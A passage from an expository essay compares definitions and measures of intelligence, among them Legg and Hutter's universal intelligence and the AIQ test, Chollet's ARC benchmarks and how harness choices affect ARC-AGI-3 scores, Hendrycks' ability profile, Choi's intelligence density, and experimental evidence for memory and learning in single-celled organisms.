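### Incomputability, no free lunch and Occam's razor

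Even with an agreed machine, nobody can calculate Υ exactly. Showing that a program is the shortest for an environment means ruling out all the shorter ones, and some of those may run forever without anyone being able to tell that they will never stop. Legg and Hutter reply by distinguishing a definition from a test, and compare intelligence with randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity. Nobody can check for every regularity, so in practice people run many statistical tests. If passing those tests were the definition, a regular sequence constructed to pass them all would count as random.

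Bridgman held that a concept is just the procedure for measuring it, and they take the opposite view. Their view is a good defence of Υ as an ideal, but it also means that any reported value is an estimate and needs separate evidence that it is close to the ideal.

By the "no free lunch" theorem, roughly, no method does better on average than any other if every possible problem counts equally. Some critics argue that this makes a universal measure of intelligence impossible, but the theorem doesn't apply to Υ, which weights environments unequally. Υ's ranking of policies therefore depends entirely on the weights. Leike and Hutter prove that for any two policies that differ in the rewards they earn, some computable environment favours the first over the second. So without weights, no policy is at least as good as another in every environment and better in some.

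So it matters whether the weights are well justified. The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* that they are not. They welcome judging decisions across a wide range of environments, but object to basing the weights on Occam's razor. They write that "simplicity" is vague and that people interpret it very differently. They also know of no serious foundation for believing that simpler environments are more likely to be real. Scientists find simple things alongside the complex things they make up, such as particles and galaxies, or organic molecules and mammals.

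The charge of vagueness is weak against this formula because, once the reference machine is fixed, K defines simplicity exactly. The second charge is more serious. Dominitz and Manski themselves cite a possible answer, a 2025 paper by Sterkenburg on statistical learning theory, the mathematics of learning from samples. The paper defends a preference for simplicity as a means to learning well, without assuming that the truth is simple. This may justify an agent in trying simple hypotheses first, but it doesn't obviously justify a measure of intelligence that gives simple environments most of the weight.

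The best reply to Dominitz and Manski's objection is probably mathematical. Only finitely many environments have programs shorter than any given length, and the weights must add up to a finite total, so any workable weighting must give very little to each sufficiently complex environment. But the weights need not halve with every added bit, and this argument doesn't determine which of two fairly simple environments should count for more. The objection therefore still holds for fairly simple environments, which contribute most to the score.

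### Attempts to run the measure

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, turned the formula into a test that a computer can run, called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). The test avoids calculating K by generating environment programs at random, one bit at a time, so that long programs turn up less often in the proportion that the weights require. The agent's score is its average reward over the sample.

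The test uses BF, a tiny programming language with eight symbols, as its reference machine, and adds an instruction that produces random values. In each round, the agent's action goes onto an input tape and the environment program runs. The first symbol the program writes becomes the reward, on a scale from −100 to +100, and the next becomes the observation. The test discards programs that run for more than 1,000 steps in a round, which makes it computable but excludes some environments. One bit of each program decides whether the signs of all its rewards are reversed, so an agent that acts at random averages zero.

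Because of that last detail, the thermostat, one of the anchor cases, would have an AIQ of zero, however well it controls a room. An agent that ignores rewards when it acts behaves identically in an environment and in its reversed twin, so the two totals cancel. A thermostat that switches on the heating whenever the observation is "cold" is such an agent. Most people would want this result, and it requires no comparison with a human being.

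Legg and Veness tested six kinds of agent, most of them on 10,000 sampled programs. Over episodes of 100,000 rounds, the agents ranked in the expected order. The random agent scored lowest, followed by one that only tracks the average reward for each action, then three versions of Q-learning, which estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring in each situation. MC-AIXI, a computable approximation to AIXI, scored highest, but it lost its lead in shorter episodes because its elaborate model of the world takes a long time to learn. The results stayed much the same when Legg and Veness changed the number of symbols on the tape or swapped the order of observation and reward.

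This is encouraging, but it is limited evidence about the reference machine because all the variants were versions of BF. Legg and Veness call it a single data point. The check on validity is also limited, because they judged that the scores "behaved sensibly" when the agents they expected to be more intelligent scored higher. That again relies on people recognizing intelligence, though here the people were experts and few would disagree about the cases.

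The AIQ results cover only small learning programs, but an LLM could take the same test. Software would put each observation and reward into the model's prompt and read its reply as an action. At the scale of the 2011 experiment, which used 10,000 environment programs with 100,000 rounds each, this would take a billion replies. An examiner would almost certainly use far fewer rounds per program, and MC-AIXI's results show that the number of rounds can change the ranking.

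Other researchers wanted tests that people and animals could take as well. They had good reason to look beyond IQ tests, because in 2003 Sanghi and Dowe wrote simple programs that scored about as well as people on them, according to *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011). *Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) proposed an "anytime" test meant for machines and any form of life, even extraterrestrial. An examiner can stop the test at any moment and still get a score, though more time gives a better estimate.

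Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, built a test of this kind with an interface for people and used it to compare people with Q-learning. As Legg and Veness describe the set-up, each environment had only 3, 6 or 9 states, with random connections between them. Reward and punishment moved through the states along a fixed, randomly generated path. The researchers estimated each environment's complexity by compressing a description of it with gzip, a file-compression program. The people did no better than Q-learning.

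Almost nobody would conclude that a basic Q-learning program is as intelligent as a person. Legg and Veness suspect that the result arose because the environments had a simple random structure of the kind that algorithms handle well. A world with nine states also suits a program that keeps a table of states and actions, while most of what a person knows is useless there. The test departed from the formula in several ways, and a fuller version might favour people. But the formula also gives a lot of weight to very small worlds. In AIQ, programs of ten symbols or fewer made up almost 40 per cent of the environments before Legg and Veness adjusted the sampling to save time. In 2007, Legg and Hutter had questioned whether people would score highly, since much of the human brain is specialised for the human senses.

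If humans turned out to have a low Υ, one could conclude either that human intelligence is narrower than people like to think or that Υ doesn't measure what they meant by "intelligence". Carnap's criteria allow the first conclusion if the new concept is fruitful enough, but a measure that gives a healthy adult the same score as a lookup table would need to support some very good general laws to make up for that result.

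### A bacterium's score

In principle, Υ applies to a bacterium as it does to anything else that senses and acts. But the formula takes the reward as given, so someone has to decide what the bacterium's reward is before calculating a score. For a program, the experimenter supplies the reward. Legg and Hutter admit that the universe itself contains no rewards for particular agents, and that a more accurate framework would have a separate goal system to interpret events and reward the agent accordingly. In people, pain and pleasure partly serve as such a system. For a bacterium, someone has to choose between, say, sugar absorbed, time survived and number of descendants, and attributing any goal to a cell needs its own justification. The choice greatly affects the result. Legg and Hutter remark that if survival or number of offspring were the measure of success, bacteria might be the most intelligent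 life on Earth.

The bacterium's score also depends on whether the experimenter presents the sugar level as the reward or only as an observation, even if the cell behaves identically in both cases. Suppose the bacterium always swims towards more sugar, and the test reverses the rewards in half the environments, as AIQ does. If the sugar level is the reward, the bacterium follows the reward in both halves and can earn a good score. If the sugar level is only an observation and the reward is something else, the bacterium behaves the same way in both halves and scores zero, like the thermostat.

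The other difficulty is putting the bacterium into environments it never meets in nature. Υ includes chess, number sequences and every other computable world, and a bacterium can take part in them only if a device turns the observations into chemicals and reads its movements as actions. Using such a device is fair in some ways, because a cell shouldn't score lower for having no hands. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013) similarly note in *On the universality of cognitive tests* that nobody should deny Stephen Hawking's intelligence because he had lost his speech and relied on assistants and equipment to communicate.

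But Hawking's equipment passed on what he had worked out, whereas a device for a bacterium could easily solve the problem itself. If it released sugar on the side of the best chess move, the bacterium would swim towards that move and win the game, although the device would have worked out every move. If the device instead encoded the board in an arbitrary mixture of chemicals, the bacterium would almost certainly fail. There are endless codes between these two, and the formula doesn't specify which to use. Testing a computer model of the cell doesn't help, because the model needs a code too. A bacterium has no definite Υ score until someone chooses a reference machine, a reward and a code, and each choice can change the score more than any difference between bacteria.

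## Intelligence as learning efficiency and as a profile of human abilities

Universal intelligence does not depend on how an agent acquired its skill. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that how a system acquires its skill matters. Developers can produce skill at almost any task by training a system on unlimited data or building in the knowledge it needs, but the system may then fail when the task changes.

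Chollet therefore defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". ARC Prize, the foundation he set up with Mike Knoop to run tests based on this idea, defines AGI as a system that can learn as efficiently as humans.

### Two learners with the same final mark

In simplified form, Chollet's measure is

I = average, over the tasks in the scope, of V × GD / (P + E)

The scope is the set of tasks on which someone wants to judge the system, and V is the value of a given level of skill at a task. The other three terms depend on the length of the shortest program that performs the task at that level, so this definition also uses Kolmogorov complexity.

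- Priors (P) are the share of that program that the system already has when it starts.
- Experience (E) is the relevant information the system receives in practice, as a share of the same length. It counts only what the system had not yet absorbed.
- Generalization difficulty (GD) is the share of the program that the practice cases don't supply. It is near 0 if the test repeats the practice, and near 1 if the practice hardly helps.

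Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shortest program is 1,000 bits long, V is 1 and GD is 0.5. Two systems reach the same skill, and both start with 200 relevant bits, so P is 0.2. The quick learner absorbs everything its trainer shows it and needs 800 bits of experience, so its score is 0.5/(0.2 + 0.8), or 0.5. The slow learner misses most of what it sees, so the trainer repeats the lessons until they total 3,800 bits, and its score is 0.5/(0.2 + 3.8), or 0.125. A test of final performance alone would rate the two equally. If the slow learner had also practised on cases very like the test, GD might fall to 0.1 and its score to 0.025.

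This simplified formula is less strict about built-in knowledge. A system that starts with the whole program has a P of 1 and an E of 0, so on this task it ties with the quick learner. It falls behind only on tasks it was not given a program for. The tasks therefore have to be new to the developers as well as to the system, as ARC Prize asks.

Learning efficiency may also be only part of what people mean by intelligence. A speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, accepts that learning efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion reduces to it. Chen's complaint that such a definition makes children more intelligent than adults also suggests that the definition leaves something out. An old doctor who learns slowly but diagnoses well is intelligent in a sense that the formula mostly doesn't measure.

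### Puzzles that hold priors and experience down

Nobody can calculate P, E or GD for a person or a language model. Chollet instead designed puzzles meant to keep P and E small and GD high. In the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as filling in every closed shape, and apply it to a new grid. Every task has its own rule, so memorized answers don't help. The only prior knowledge the puzzles require is what psychologists call core knowledge, for example that objects persist and collide, and that a shape has an inside and an outside.

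The puzzles stayed hard for machines for about five years. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20 per cent of the private tasks by brute-force program search. In 2024 the best score was 53.5 per cent, from systems that kept training during the test. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with tasks that take people about 300 seconds each instead of 30, and that year's winning entry solved 24 per cent.

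The large commercial models then improved quickly on both versions, and the foundation believes that training on ARC-like puzzles explains part of this. A developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the correct solutions, repeating the process millions of times. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning, although the prompt gave only numbers and did not mention ARC or its colour code. This could have happened without anyone deliberately training the model on ARC. But in Chollet's terms, the model no longer had little experience, and outsiders could not tell how much it had.

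### Counting moves in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small video games without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, can press a few keys and sometimes click, and must discover what these actions do and what counts as winning. To keep the games distinct, the designers checked whether a single program that solved two games could be at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate solutions. If it could, they judged the games probably too alike. This check is roughly similar to measuring generalization difficulty, because it estimates how much of one solution carries over to another.

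Version 3 also measures some of the experience a player needs, by counting actions. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the system takes *a*, it scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level, with a cap on the credit for beating the baseline. A system that takes 20 actions where the baseline is 10 gets 25 per cent, and one that takes 100 gets 1 per cent. Later levels count for more. In a game of five levels, a system that finishes only the first three at the human rate gets 40 per cent for the game, and one that needs twice as many actions for the same three levels gets 10 per cent.

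*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that only actions in the game count, however long the system thinks before choosing them.

The human baseline is also higher than the average tester's performance. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept only games that at least two of them finished. The baseline for a level is roughly the median among the people who completed it, which excludes those who got stuck. The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games means that every game was solved by some people, not that any one person solved them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48 per cent on the public games.

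### One model, two scores

At release, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score on the official list, 0.50 per cent. By July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2 per cent, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7 or 99.9 per cent, depending on its harness, the software around a model that controls what it sees, which tools it can use and what it remembers between moves.

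ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for several settings that control how much the model reasons before answering. The standard harness lets every model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own features for preserving the model's hidden reasoning and summarizing long histories.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
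| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI had found the reason for such gaps in July, when it investigated why its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8 per cent. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the old material, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra also support this explanation.

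The bottom row of the table suggests that preserving hidden reasoning explains only part of the gap. The gap is more than 60 points even with reasoning switched off, when there should be little to preserve. The handling of long histories probably accounts for much of that difference. Under the standard harness, Astra also did better with no reasoning than with a little. Perhaps a model that cannot reason privately writes more of its reasoning in the notes, which are kept for the next move, but ARC Prize doesn't offer an explanation.

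The scores therefore measure a model together with a memory. Chollet's formula doesn't specify whether the memory is part of the system being measured or an aid to it. For a comparison with people, 99.9 per cent seems the fairer figure, because the human testers could remember their thoughts from a minute earlier. For a comparison between models, the standard harness is better because every model gets the same one. TNW makes this point about a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9 per cent and Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from different harnesses. On the same harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent and Sol 7.8 per cent.

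Some harnesses also contain their designers' solutions. A team at Duke University built one with a few of the public games in mind. In a variant of one game it raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent, but in another the model scored 0 with or without it. The foundation concludes that scores achieved with such a harness measure the intelligence of the people who built it. OpenAI's memory features are different, because OpenAI developed them for long conversations and programming in general.

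The foundation also takes the Duke result as proof that models can perceive the games well enough, even though they read each frame as text while people look at a picture. The full title of *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* attributes poor results on the test to perception rather than planning. The Duke result doesn't quite rule out this explanation, because the harness let the model run code that reorganized its past observations, which may have made the grids easier to read.

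### What kind of efficiency Astra has

With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model has learned how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games.

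Astra was much less efficient in other respects. The 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games in the test set, while a human tester cost about $13 per attempted game before bonuses. ARC Prize estimates that the energy a tester's brain uses would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game if bought as electricity. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the benchmarks, also found that systems with similar accuracy can differ in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand. Chollet's formula leaves out money and energy, so using more of them doesn't make Astra less intelligent by his definition.

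Unlike the formula, the action count leaves out what a system knew beforehand. Before playing the games, Astra had trained on an enormous amount of text, and the human testers had years of everyday experience. Novel games reduce the advantage that either gets from this, but nobody has measured by how much. The result is strong evidence that Astra learns new games of this kind efficiently, given what it already knew, but it doesn't show that Astra learns efficiently when counting from the beginning of its training.

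*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that Chollet's approach may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence. Astra's near-perfect score makes this objection harder to dismiss. ARC Prize itself declines to call Astra AGI, partly because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of what people do. It in effect concedes that a system can match people on everything the test covers without matching them on everything the definition of AGI requires.

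### A profile of ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, October 2025) also uses people as the standard, but does so by listing what an educated adult can do and checking a system against each item. The list is based on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model of human abilities, which psychologists built by finding which test scores tend to rise and fall together from person to person. Ten abilities each contribute 10 per cent of the total score: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, visual processing, auditory processing, and speed.

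GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 a little under 60, and neither earned any points for storing long-term memories. Both models are now old, but the profile still helps to explain the gap between harnesses. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system can use a strength to hide a weakness. For example, a model with no lasting memory can compensate by keeping a very long text in its context window. The Provider Adapter does something similar. A profile would show that the system lacks the ability, but a score on the games would show only that it managed without it.

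Adding up the ten scores is harder to justify. Boring's case for adding up a person's test scores relies on the fact that people who are strong in one ability tend to be strong in others. That pattern evidently doesn't hold for a machine that is excellent at mathematics but cannot form a lasting memory, so the total may not measure any single thing. The equal weights are also a convention, and under them a system could score 90 per cent while forgetting every conversation as soon as it ended.

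### Independent answers per bit

A definition can also ignore how a system learned and look at how compactly it holds its answers. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, proposes a number called intelligence density:

I(S) = log N(S) / C(S)

C is the number of bits needed to describe the system S, which for a neural network is the size of its weights. N is the number of independent outputs that S can produce from different inputs. Two outputs are independent if knowing one doesn't help predict the other. This rules out a river, because its behaviour on one slope is almost entirely predictable from how it runs down a slightly gentler one. To account for correctness, Choi requires an output to follow closely from its own context, as 12 follows from "3 × 4", so a good answer is predictable from its question but not from the answers to unrelated questions.

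For example, a multiplication table of all the single-digit products has 100 entries of about 7 bits each, so C is 700 and the density is log₂ 100/700, or about 0.01. A table that goes up to 100 × 100 has 10,000 entries. Even at 7 bits each, C is 70,000 and the density falls to about 0.0002. The multiplication method taught in school takes about 800 bits to describe, however long the numbers are, so its density for n-digit numbers is about 6.6n/800, which is 0.08 for ten digits and 8 for a thousand.

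Choi says a system knows a domain if its description stays the same length while its independent outputs increase without limit. If the description must grow with the outputs, as a lookup table's does, the system only memorizes. Choi applies this to Blockhead, Ned Block's imaginary machine that stores a reply to every possible conversation up to some length. Blockhead would pass a Turing test, but its density for conversations of 100 words would be about 10⁻⁴⁰⁰. By Choi's definition, language models and human brains both know their domains.

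Ng (2025), in *On the Definition of Intelligence*, takes the opposite view of memorizing. Ng calls a system intelligent with respect to a concept if, given examples of the concept, it can produce more that a chosen judge cannot distinguish from the originals, within a set tolerance. A system that relies on memorized examples can qualify, and so can a language model that no longer learns, because Ng treats learning speed as a separate quality. This definition fits the old doctor better than Chollet's does, but it depends heavily on the choice of judge.

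Choi's rule against lookup tables is clear, but density is a poor guide to intelligence. A single logic gate has a density of 0.25. The human brain, which Choi puts at about 10¹⁴ bits, would need some 25 trillion bits' worth of independent outputs to match it. Choi replies that the test is whether density keeps growing, not how large it is at any one point. But a system can only pass or fail that test, and both the brain and the school method of multiplication pass.

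Choi's definition may also count a thermostat as intelligent. If the domain is a single temperature reading, the thermostat has two outputs, on and off, and is like the logic gate. But if the domain is a series of n readings, the thermostat can produce up to 2ⁿ different series of correct decisions with a mechanism that never grows, so its density increases without limit as n grows. Choi lets n be the number of words or word-pieces that a language model generates, and it is hard to see why the number of readings shouldn't count in the same way. Unless Choi can rule this out, the definition gets one of the two firm anchor cases wrong.

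### Beyond the human scope

No bacterium or fly can take an ARC test. The games require a player that can look at a screen, and one item of core knowledge is recognizing that some objects pursue goals. A profile that includes reading and mathematics would score both creatures close to zero, regardless of how well they cope with their own surroundings. Choi's formula doesn't require anything human, but his table of examples ranges from rocks to brains and includes no cell or non-human animal. To add a bacterium, someone would have to decide whether its outputs are its movements or the proteins it makes, and Choi accepts that a different level of description yields a different system.

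Chollet replies that intelligence is always relative to a scope, and that a human scope is the right one for measuring human-like intelligence. His formula can then cover other creatures if someone defines scopes for them. For a bacterium, the scope might be a set of chemical mazes. A bacterium that inherited its whole method of finding sugar would do well only in mazes where that method works. One that learned to follow a chemical its ancestors had never met would do better across the set. The score would then depend on learning rather than resemblance to a person, which would meet the range requirement.

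A bacterium's score of 0.3 on chemical mazes and a person's score of 0.3 on grid puzzles have no common unit, so they don't show that the two are equally intelligent. Comparing learners on the same task can also mislead. Ng cites pigeons that learned in 15 to 30 days to classify slides of breast tissue with up to 95 per cent accuracy. If the scope included only classifying slides, a pigeon might look like a faster learner than a pathologist, who trained for years, because the scope would leave out everything else the pathologist learned.

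Measuring learning efficiency also requires deciding when the learner begins. If a bacterium begins when its parent cell divides, everything it inherited through evolution counts as priors. If the learner is the whole line of descent, much of that inheritance counts as experience. The same choice arises for an LLM, whose training could count as either priors or experience.

Chollet's reply therefore keeps a single definition but gives up a single scale for ranking a cell, a fly and a language model together. It meets the range requirement only in that it gives a usable verdict on each system. Part of the difficulty is that the baseline is human, but ARC-AGI-3's designers also calculated one that needs no people. To make sure that nobody could win by luck, they worked out how often random moves would complete a level, which was exactly 1 in 355 for the opening level of one game. An experimenter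 could make the same kind of calculation for a cell in a maze.

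## What single cells can do

Bacteria normally face something close to a maze of chemicals, and biologists know in unusual detail how *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, copes with one. Its behaviour is the best understood case in basal cognition, the study of how organisms without nervous systems sense, remember, learn and decide, and of how these abilities evolved. Some findings in this field are secure, but biologists have argued about others for most of a century. A definition that covers single cells has to address both.

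### A bacterium's memory of a few seconds

*E. coli* swims by rotating several long filaments on its surface. When all the motors turn anticlockwise, the filaments form a bundle and push the cell forward for about a second, which biologists call a run. When one or more motors reverse, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles on the spot for about a tenth of a second, then sets off in a new and mostly random direction. The cell cannot steer. It gets closer to food, a behaviour called chemotaxis, by tumbling less often while conditions improve:

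1. Molecules of an attractive chemical, such as a sugar, bind to receptors on the cell and make an enzyme attached to them less active.
2. When active, this enzyme switches on a small protein that drifts to the motors and makes them reverse. With the enzyme less active, the cell tumbles less and the present run lasts longer.
3. Meanwhile a second enzyme attaches methyl groups, which are small chemical tags, to the receptors. The tags make the first enzyme active again. Tagging takes seconds, so the number of tags reflects the concentration a few seconds ago.
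4. If the concentration keeps rising, tagging lags behind and the cell keeps running. If the concentration levels off, the tags catch up and tumbling returns to its usual rate. If it falls, the receptors have too many tags and the cell tumbles sooner, until a third enzyme removes some.

The methyl groups are therefore a memory, and the tumbling rate depends on how the present concentration compares with the remembered one. Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland showed in 1972 that cells of a related bacterium, *Salmonella*, make this comparison. They suddenly mixed the cells into a stronger solution that was the same everywhere. The cells still stopped tumbling for a while, as if they were swimming towards a higher concentration.

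Biophysicists have since measured how much information the cell acquires. One bit would be enough to tell whether it is swimming up or down the gradient, but Henry Mattingly and colleagues found in 2021 that *E. coli* makes its decisions with much less. They also showed that the information a cell acquires limits how fast it can climb the gradient, and that real cells climb at close to that limit. In *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2025) found that the cells sense far less accurately than physics allows. The physical limit arises because molecules reach the receptors at random, which had been the usual explanation for why the cells don't acquire more information.

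The biologist Ken Cheng thinks comparing two moments and acting on the difference is enough for cognition. "All life is cognitive," he says in The Transmitter's *Cognition in brainless organisms is redefining what it means to learn*. Chemotaxis is harder to call learning, because soon after the concentration settles, the cell tumbles exactly as it did before.

### A slime mould in a maze

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* spends part of its life as one giant cell with many nuclei and a network of tubes, and it can cover hundreds of square centimetres. In 2000 Toshiyuki Nakagaki and colleagues let it fill a small maze and put food at two points. Over several hours the cell withdrew from the dead ends and the longer routes, leaving a thick tube between the two points. It reliably abandoned a route about a fifth longer than the alternative, but when two routes were almost equal in length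 it was about as likely to keep either.

A mouse explores a maze by going down one path at a time, whereas *Physarum* starts by being everywhere in it. What it does next needs very little machinery. Gyllingberg, Tian and Sumpter (2025), in *A minimal model of cognition based on oscillatory and current-based reinforcement processes*, build on earlier models in which a tube thickens when a lot of fluid flows through it and otherwise shrinks. In their version, a tube's capacity D changes at the rate

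dD/dt = q(ΔN/l)D − λD

where ΔN is the difference in the amount of material at the tube's two ends, l is its length, q is the strength of the thickening and λ the rate of shrinking.

Suppose two tubes, 4 cm and 6 cm long, join the same two points. Both may thicken at first, but as they widen, material passes more easily and ΔN falls. When qΔN/4 has fallen to λ, the short tube only just holds its size, while the long tube thickens at only two thirds of the rate at which it shrinks, so it wastes away. No part of the cell compares the two lengths. Mathematicians have proved that an earlier model of this kind ends with the shortest path in a network of any shape.

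*Physarum* has since solved problems related to the maze. Gyllingberg and colleagues cite experiments in which it built a transport network with the same layout as the Tokyo railways and avoided patches it had already exploited. Whether finding a short path through a maze is intelligent depends on whether the definition is based on the result or on how the cell reached it. The reward formula and the profile of abilities would both count the result, if the slime mould could be tested.

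### Three kinds of learning and their controls

In *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells*, Gershman, Balbi and colleagues (2021) define learning as any persistent and adaptive change in an organism's behaviour as a function of its experience. They admit that this definition is too broad, since it also covers growing up and getting hungry. Experimenters therefore look for particular kinds of learning, each of which is easy to confuse with something else.

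| Kind | What happens | What else could explain it | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habituation | The response to a repeated harmless stimulus weakens | The organism is tired or its sensors are worn out | Give a stronger or different stimulus and look for a full response |
| Sensitisation | The response grows after strong or repeated stimulation | The organism was changing anyway | Observe others over the same time without the strong stimulus |
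| Associative learning | A neutral stimulus comes to produce a response because it predicts another stimulus | The second stimulus made the organism more responsive to everything | Give others both stimuli equally often, but at unrelated times |

The standard example of associative learning, also called conditioning, is Ivan Pavlov's dogs, which salivated at a signal that food was coming. The control in the last row matters most for cells, because an organism that has just had a shock may react more strongly to a tone even if the two have never been paired.

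*Physarum* passes the test for habituation. In 2016 Romain Boisseau and colleagues made it cross a bridge containing quinine or caffeine, which repelled but did not harm it, to reach food. It crossed slowly at first, but over several days it came to cross about as readily as it did a clean bridge. A slime mould used to quinine still hesitated at caffeine, and one used to caffeine still hesitated at quinine, which is evidence against general exhaustion as the explanation. The aversion returned after two days without the chemical. The survey *Perspectives on Principles of Cellular Behavior from the Biophysics of Protists* reports that one *Physarum* can pass the habituation on to another when the two cells fuse, so the memory must lie in something that moves between them.

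### Stentor's escape routine and its two memories

*Stentor* is a trumpet-shaped cell that lives in ponds and is big enough to see with the naked eye. It anchors itself, filters food from the water and contracts into a ball when disturbed. Around the start of the twentieth century, the zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings repeatedly irritated *Stentor roeseli* and saw it bend away, then change the beating of its cilia (the hairs that drive water past it), then contract, and finally let go and swim off. Jennings considered this a simple form of learning, because the same irritation came to produce a different and more effective response, and he carefully tried to rule out fatigue.

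Later researchers could not reproduce the sequence, and most experts dropped it. The failed replication had used another species of *Stentor*. In 2019 Joseph Dexter, Sudhakaran Prabakaran and Jeremy Gunawardena tested *S. roeseli* again and found the ordered responses. Gershman and colleagues say that this vindicates Jennings. Gunawardena is an author of both papers, so their judgment is not independent, but the mistake over the species is clear. It is less clear that the sequence is learning. A cell that tries less demanding responses before more demanding ones needs to keep track of its place in the sequence, but it could do that without behaving differently the next time.

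The case for habituation is stronger and comes from a related species, *Stentor coeruleus*. If an experimenter taps its dish repeatedly, it contracts less and less often. A stronger tap still produces a full contraction, so the cell is not just tired. Habituation makes sense for *Stentor* because it cannot feed while contracted and most bumps in a pond are harmless. In 1969 David Wood found that after a rest, the cells contracted about as readily as at the beginning but stopped responding sooner than they had the first time. Rajan and Marshall replicated this in 2025.

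*A quantitative portrait of habituation in Stentor coeruleus* measures the effect on a much larger scale. Each cell received two series of 60 taps, with one, two or three minutes between taps and a rest of one, two, three or five hours between the series. Testing 100 cells in each of the twelve combinations gave 144,000 recorded responses. The cells learned faster the second time, so a second, longer-lasting memory must have survived the rest. If a cell had just one memory, which every tap raised and which faded during rest, then a given readiness to contract would always go with the same state of that memory, and the cell would learn at the same speed both times. The study has public reviews at the journal *eLife* but has not yet been revised in response.

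Biologists are still working out what the memories consist of. UC San Francisco (2026) reported that *Stentor* learns with molecular machinery like that of neurons. But *Molecular pathways for learning in the single-cell Stentor coeruleus* (2026) reports in its abstract that drugs that block protein synthesis speed up habituation in *Stentor*, contrary to their effects in animals. So the cell and the animal can meet the same behavioural definition through mechanisms that are only partly alike.

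### Gelber's wire

Claims that a cell can connect two events have met much more criticism. In the early 1950s the psychologist Beatrice Gelber trained *Paramecium aurelia*, a single-celled organism that swims and eats bacteria. She lowered a wire into the fluid for 15 seconds at a time, coating it with bacteria on every third trial. When she lowered a clean wire after training, more cells clung to it than before training, and more than in an untrained group. Cells exposed to the wire equally often but always without food showed no such change. Gelber later reported that the memory lasted three hours if she spaced out the training but not if she crowded it together. In further work, she reported that it could last twelve hours.

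The psychologist Donald Jensen objected that some bacteria stayed behind when the wire was removed, so the cells might have gathered there because the fluid was rich in food. Gelber replied that she routinely stirred the fluid between trials, and that Jensen had used bacteria at concentrations several orders of magnitude above hers. Katz and Deterline reproduced her main result, but found that it disappeared if they stirred the fluid vigorously before the last test.

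Gershman and colleagues suggest that stirring may have made the cells unlearn the association. Stirring spreads food everywhere, so the wire no longer predicts it, and animals also stop responding to a signal when food becomes just as common without it. This is possible, but a single stir after training seems like little experience to unlearn from. Another reviewer had suggested that stirring might simply disturb the cells, just as even a well-trained rat might refuse to run a maze right after being shaken. *Integrative Neuroscience of Paramecium, a “Swimming Neuron”* accepts that stirring might erase learning, but is more doubtful about the evidence as a whole, because many studies of learning in *Paramecium* lack proper controls. The two sides dispute whether the trained response came from a memory in the cell or from a change in the water. Moving trained cells into clean fluid, letting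 them settle and then testing them would address this more directly than stirring does.

A 1979 study had a better control. Todd Hennessey and colleagues paired a vibration with an electric shock until paramecia tried to escape in response to the vibration alone. Control cells that received vibrations and shocks at unrelated times did not learn to do this. According to Scientific American's *Can a Cell Remember?*, the memory lasted at least 24 hours, and the cells could apparently tell a 300-hertz tone from a 500-hertz one. But other attempts to condition such cells with shock or heat failed.

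In *Where Association Ends* (2021), Loy, Carnero-Sierra and colleagues reviewed this literature from the standpoint of the psychology of learning, a field that is strict about experimental controls. They concluded that more than a century of experiments has produced no adequate evidence of associative learning in single-celled organisms. Gershman and colleagues, writing in the same year, think Gelber's work convincingly shows it, though they call the evidence from most of the other early experiments equivocal. On *Paramecium*, the doubters seem to have the better case for now, because one well-controlled success among several failures is a reason to repeat the experiment but not much more.

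### Amoebae and double taps

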